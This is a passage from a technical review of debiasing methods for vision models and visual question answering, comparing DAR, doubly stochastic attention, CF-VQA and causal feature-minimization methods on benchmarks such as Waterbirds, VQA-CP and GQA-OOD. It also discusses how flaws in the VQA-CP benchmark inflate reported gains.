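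This measure comes from changing the input, unlike an attention map, so it is good evidence that DAR relies less on the digit. But nothing in the attention module itself makes it select causes. When Chew and Wang trained it to predict the digit instead, the object's share fell to 6.1%. The balanced set determines which feature the module selects, whereas CATT and CaaM are supposed to find the right features without a balanced set.

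The main comparison used ResNet-18 without pretraining on six datasets. It reports accuracy on all images in which the spurious correlation fails, which is a different measure from worst-group accuracy. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group reweighting | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and object pairs | 67.5% | 76.1% | 78.9% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
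| Spawrious (generated photographs) | 89.2% | 95.8% | 95.0% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 75.0% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Spuco-Animals | 39.8% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| CelebA (faces) | 90.8% | 92.8% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 79.4% | 82.2% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

DAR beat last-layer retraining on every dataset, by 1.2 to 4.0 points. Group DRO did better than DAR on Waterbirds, and discarding images until the groups were equal in size did slightly better on Spawrious (98.8%). Three methods that try to infer the spurious attribute from the training loss, without labels or a balanced set, helped much less, and the best of them improved on ordinary training by 1.8 to 6.0 points. CaaM works with similarly limited information, so these methods would be a fairer comparison for it than group DRO.

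Chew and Wang also controlled for capacity, which the CATT experiments did not. They retrained the last convolutional layer along with the final layer, which adjusted more parameters than DAR but still performed worse. On coloured digits, DAR did no better than last-layer retraining. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels in those images, so choosing positions can't separate them.

### Does another way of normalizing attention help?

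A simpler change is to replace the softmax function. In *Your Attention Matters*, Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared softmax with four alternatives in small vision transformers. Doubly stochastic attention did best on their preferred measure, the share of its accuracy on clean images that a model keeps when the images are corrupted.

In doubly stochastic attention, the weights each token gives add up to one, and so do the weights it receives. The layer does this by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of the attention matrix. Suppose one token divides its attention 0.9 and 0.1 between a ground patch and a wing patch, and another divides it 0.8 and 0.2. The ground patch receives 1.7 in total and the wing patch 0.3. Rescaling changes the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 for the first token and 0.4 and 0.6 for the second, so each patch receives 1.

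This stops a single ground patch from dominating, but it limits an important wing patch in the same way. It also doesn't limit the total for the background, which may cover most of the image.

The main experiments do not test spurious correlations, despite the paper's full title. They add fog to the images, and the fog does not indicate the class. The table shows accuracy after training on clear images:

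| Dataset | Softmax, clear test | Softmax, foggy test | Doubly stochastic, clear test | Doubly stochastic, foggy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.6% | 67.0% | 88.0% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.0% | 33.5% | 59.2% | 29.0% |
| Imagenette | 77.0% | 63.0% | 75.3% | 63.5% |

Under this shift, doubly stochastic attention was at most half a point better than softmax and was clearly worse on CIFAR-100. Its advantage was larger when fog covered both the training and test images (84.0% against 81.5% on CIFAR-10), but that comparison involves no shift between the two sets. These results don't show whether either kind of attention would ignore a background that predicts the label.

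### Visual questions with changed answers

In VQA v1, a dataset of questions about images, a model could get about 40% of questions about sports right by always answering "tennis". *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) introduced VQA-CP ("changing priors") to expose this kind of shortcut. Its second version sorts the questions from VQA v2 into 65 types by their first few words, groups them by type and answer, and assigns each group entirely to training or testing. The usual answer to a type of question in training is therefore often rare in the test.

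Every existing model that Agrawal and colleagues tested did much worse on the new split, VQA-CP, than on the ordinary split. A model with stacked attention layers beat a modular network on the ordinary split but lost to it on VQA-CP.

CF-VQA, a method by Niu, Tang and colleagues (2021) in *Counterfactual VQA*, uses causal inference but leaves the attention layers alone. It treats language bias as the direct effect of the question on the answer, and subtracts this effect from the total:

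1. During training, one branch of the model sees only the question, another only the image, and a third both. Each branch gives every possible answer a score.
2. The model adds the three scores and applies log σ, the logarithm of the sigmoid function, to get the total effect.
3. At test time, it repeats the calculation with the scores from the image and combined branches replaced by a constant that is the same for every answer. The result represents what the question alone suggests.
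4. It subtracts the second result from the first and chooses the answer with the largest difference.

Suppose the question is "What color are the bananas?" and the picture shows green ones. The question-only branch scores "yellow" 3 and "green" 0, while the other two branches together add 0 for "yellow" and 2 for "green". The totals are 3 and 2, so an ordinary model would answer "yellow". Applying log σ turns these totals into −0.05 and −0.13. Replacing the other two branches' scores with a constant of zero gives −0.05 and −0.69 instead. Subtracting these from the first pair leaves 0 for "yellow" and 0.57 for "green", so CF-VQA answers "green".

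CF-VQA's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of constant. The S-MRL base model scores 38.46% on its own. Adding CF-VQA raised this to 55.05% when Niu and colleagues used the same constant for every answer, but gave 38.06% when they used values based on answer frequencies in the training set. They argue that equal values are a safer way to represent a missing image, but the causal graph doesn't determine which values to use.

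### Exploiting how the test was built

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found three problems with how researchers used VQA-CP. The first is that answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in training, and most methods exploit this, whether or not their designers intended it. Suppose 90% of training answers to a type of question are "yes" and 90% of test answers are "no". A program that answers at random, with "yes" 10% of the time and "no" 90% of the time, will be right in 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of cases without using the image. Answering at random with the training frequencies would give only 18%.

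The second problem is that VQA-CP has no validation set, so many researchers chose their settings using the test set. Those settings can accidentally favour the test set's inverted answer frequencies. The third is that researchers usually checked in-distribution accuracy by training a new copy of the model on VQA v2. That dataset pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so it has less language bias to correct and overcorrection is harder to see.

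To demonstrate the problem, Teney and colleagues built deliberately simple methods, including one that answers at random, and beat the best published results on some types of question. One of their methods pairs each question with a random image as well as the correct one, and trains the model to give the right answer a low score when the image is random. The table shows how this and other methods changed the accuracy of Bottom-Up Top-Down, using figures collected by Niu and colleagues. HINT trains the model to attend to regions that people consider relevant.

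| Method | VQA-CP v2, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 39.74% | 42.27% | 11.93% | 46.05% | 63.48% |
| HINT | 46.73% | 67.27% | 10.61% | 45.88% | 63.38% |
| CF-VQA | 53.55% | 91.15% | 13.03% | 44.97% | 63.54% |
| Random images | 55.37% | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% | 57.24% |

The random-image method scored higher than CF-VQA on VQA-CP but did much worse on VQA v2. Niu and colleagues exclude the method from their direct comparison because it changes the training data.

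Almost all of CF-VQA's improvement comes from yes-or-no questions. It gained 48.9 points on these and 1.1 on questions about numbers, and lost 1.1 on the rest. When the test set inverts answer frequencies, avoiding the common training answer helps most on questions with only two likely answers, because ruling out one leaves the other. CF-VQA may use the image better, but a method that simply avoided the common training answer would also produce this pattern. Its stable score on VQA v2 doesn't show which explanation is right, for the reason Teney and colleagues give.

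The results for HINT have a similar weakness. *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) cites work in which making a model attend to random regions helped at least as much as making it attend to relevant ones. In text experiments by Herrewijnen and colleagues, random words were often as good as human-highlighted ones. An improvement from guided attention therefore doesn't prove that the guidance identified the relevant regions or words.

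### Rare answers without an inverted test

Kervadec and colleagues designed GQA-OOD to avoid these problems. It keeps the usual training set of GQA, a collection of automatically generated questions about real images, and compares accuracy on questions with frequent and rare answers. It groups questions by context, such as the colour of roses, and keeps only groups in which some answers are clearly more common than others. An answer is rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. For example, if a group has 100 questions and five possible answers, the average is 20, so an answer that occurs 24 times or fewer is rare.

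GQA-OOD tests both frequent and rare answers, so a model can't succeed by reversing its usual answers. It also has a shifted validation set, so researchers don't need to tune their methods on the test set. Kervadec and colleagues tried seven models and three bias-reduction methods, and found that all of them had trouble with rare answers.

*Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization* (Patil, Maharana and Bansal, 2023) tested two causal methods on VQA-CP and GQA-OOD. The first, ATE-D, compresses the features of a biased model and clusters them into a confounder dictionary. It then gives less weight to features that resemble the dictionary, which Patil and colleagues present as a form of back-door adjustment. The second, TE-D, learns a simplified version of the features that can still predict the answer and subtracts it. Both methods treat the simplest useful features as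 spurious, so they could remove a reliable feature that happens to be simple.

Patil and colleagues applied both methods to LXMERT. Its usual pre-training includes VQA v2, the source of the questions in VQA-CP, so a pre-trained LXMERT could already have seen the test questions. They therefore trained it from scratch for the VQA-CP test. They also tested the VQA-CP models on images edited to remove objects irrelevant to the question.

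| Model | GQA (in-distribution) | GQA-OOD, frequent answers | GQA-OOD, rare answers | VQA-CP | VQA-CP, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 59.8% | 57.7% | 49.8% | 41.2% | 35.0% |
| With ATE-D | 60.0% | 59.9% | 50.8% | 42.2% | 35.8% |
| With TE-D | 59.9% | 60.1% | 51.4% | 43.4% | 36.7% |

Both methods helped on every test, but the gains on GQA-OOD were larger for frequent answers (2.2 and 2.4 points) than for rare ones (1.0 and 1.6). A method that made the model rely less on common answers should have helped more with rare ones. Removing irrelevant objects from the images also lowered the corrected models' accuracy slightly more than plain LXMERT's, so the gains don't seem to come from ignoring those objects.

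Methods without this causal derivation did as well or better on VQA-CP. IRM scored 42.7%, between the two causal methods. D-VQA, which targets biases from the question and the image separately, scored 52.4% on the normal images and 44.6% on the edited ones. GenB, which uses an ensemble of models, scored 52.8% on the normal images and 41.3% on the edited ones. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that adding or rebalancing training examples takes more work but gives better results than correcting features, including with their own methods.

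None of these comparisons on Waterbirds, VQA-CP or GQA-OOD includes CATT or CaaM, so they provide no independent check of either module. It remains unknown whether CaaM would beat an ordinary network with a retrained last layer, or whether CATT's gain on VQA2.0 would hold if the distribution of answers changed. A test of CATT on VQA-CP would also have to avoid the leak from LXMERT's pre-training.
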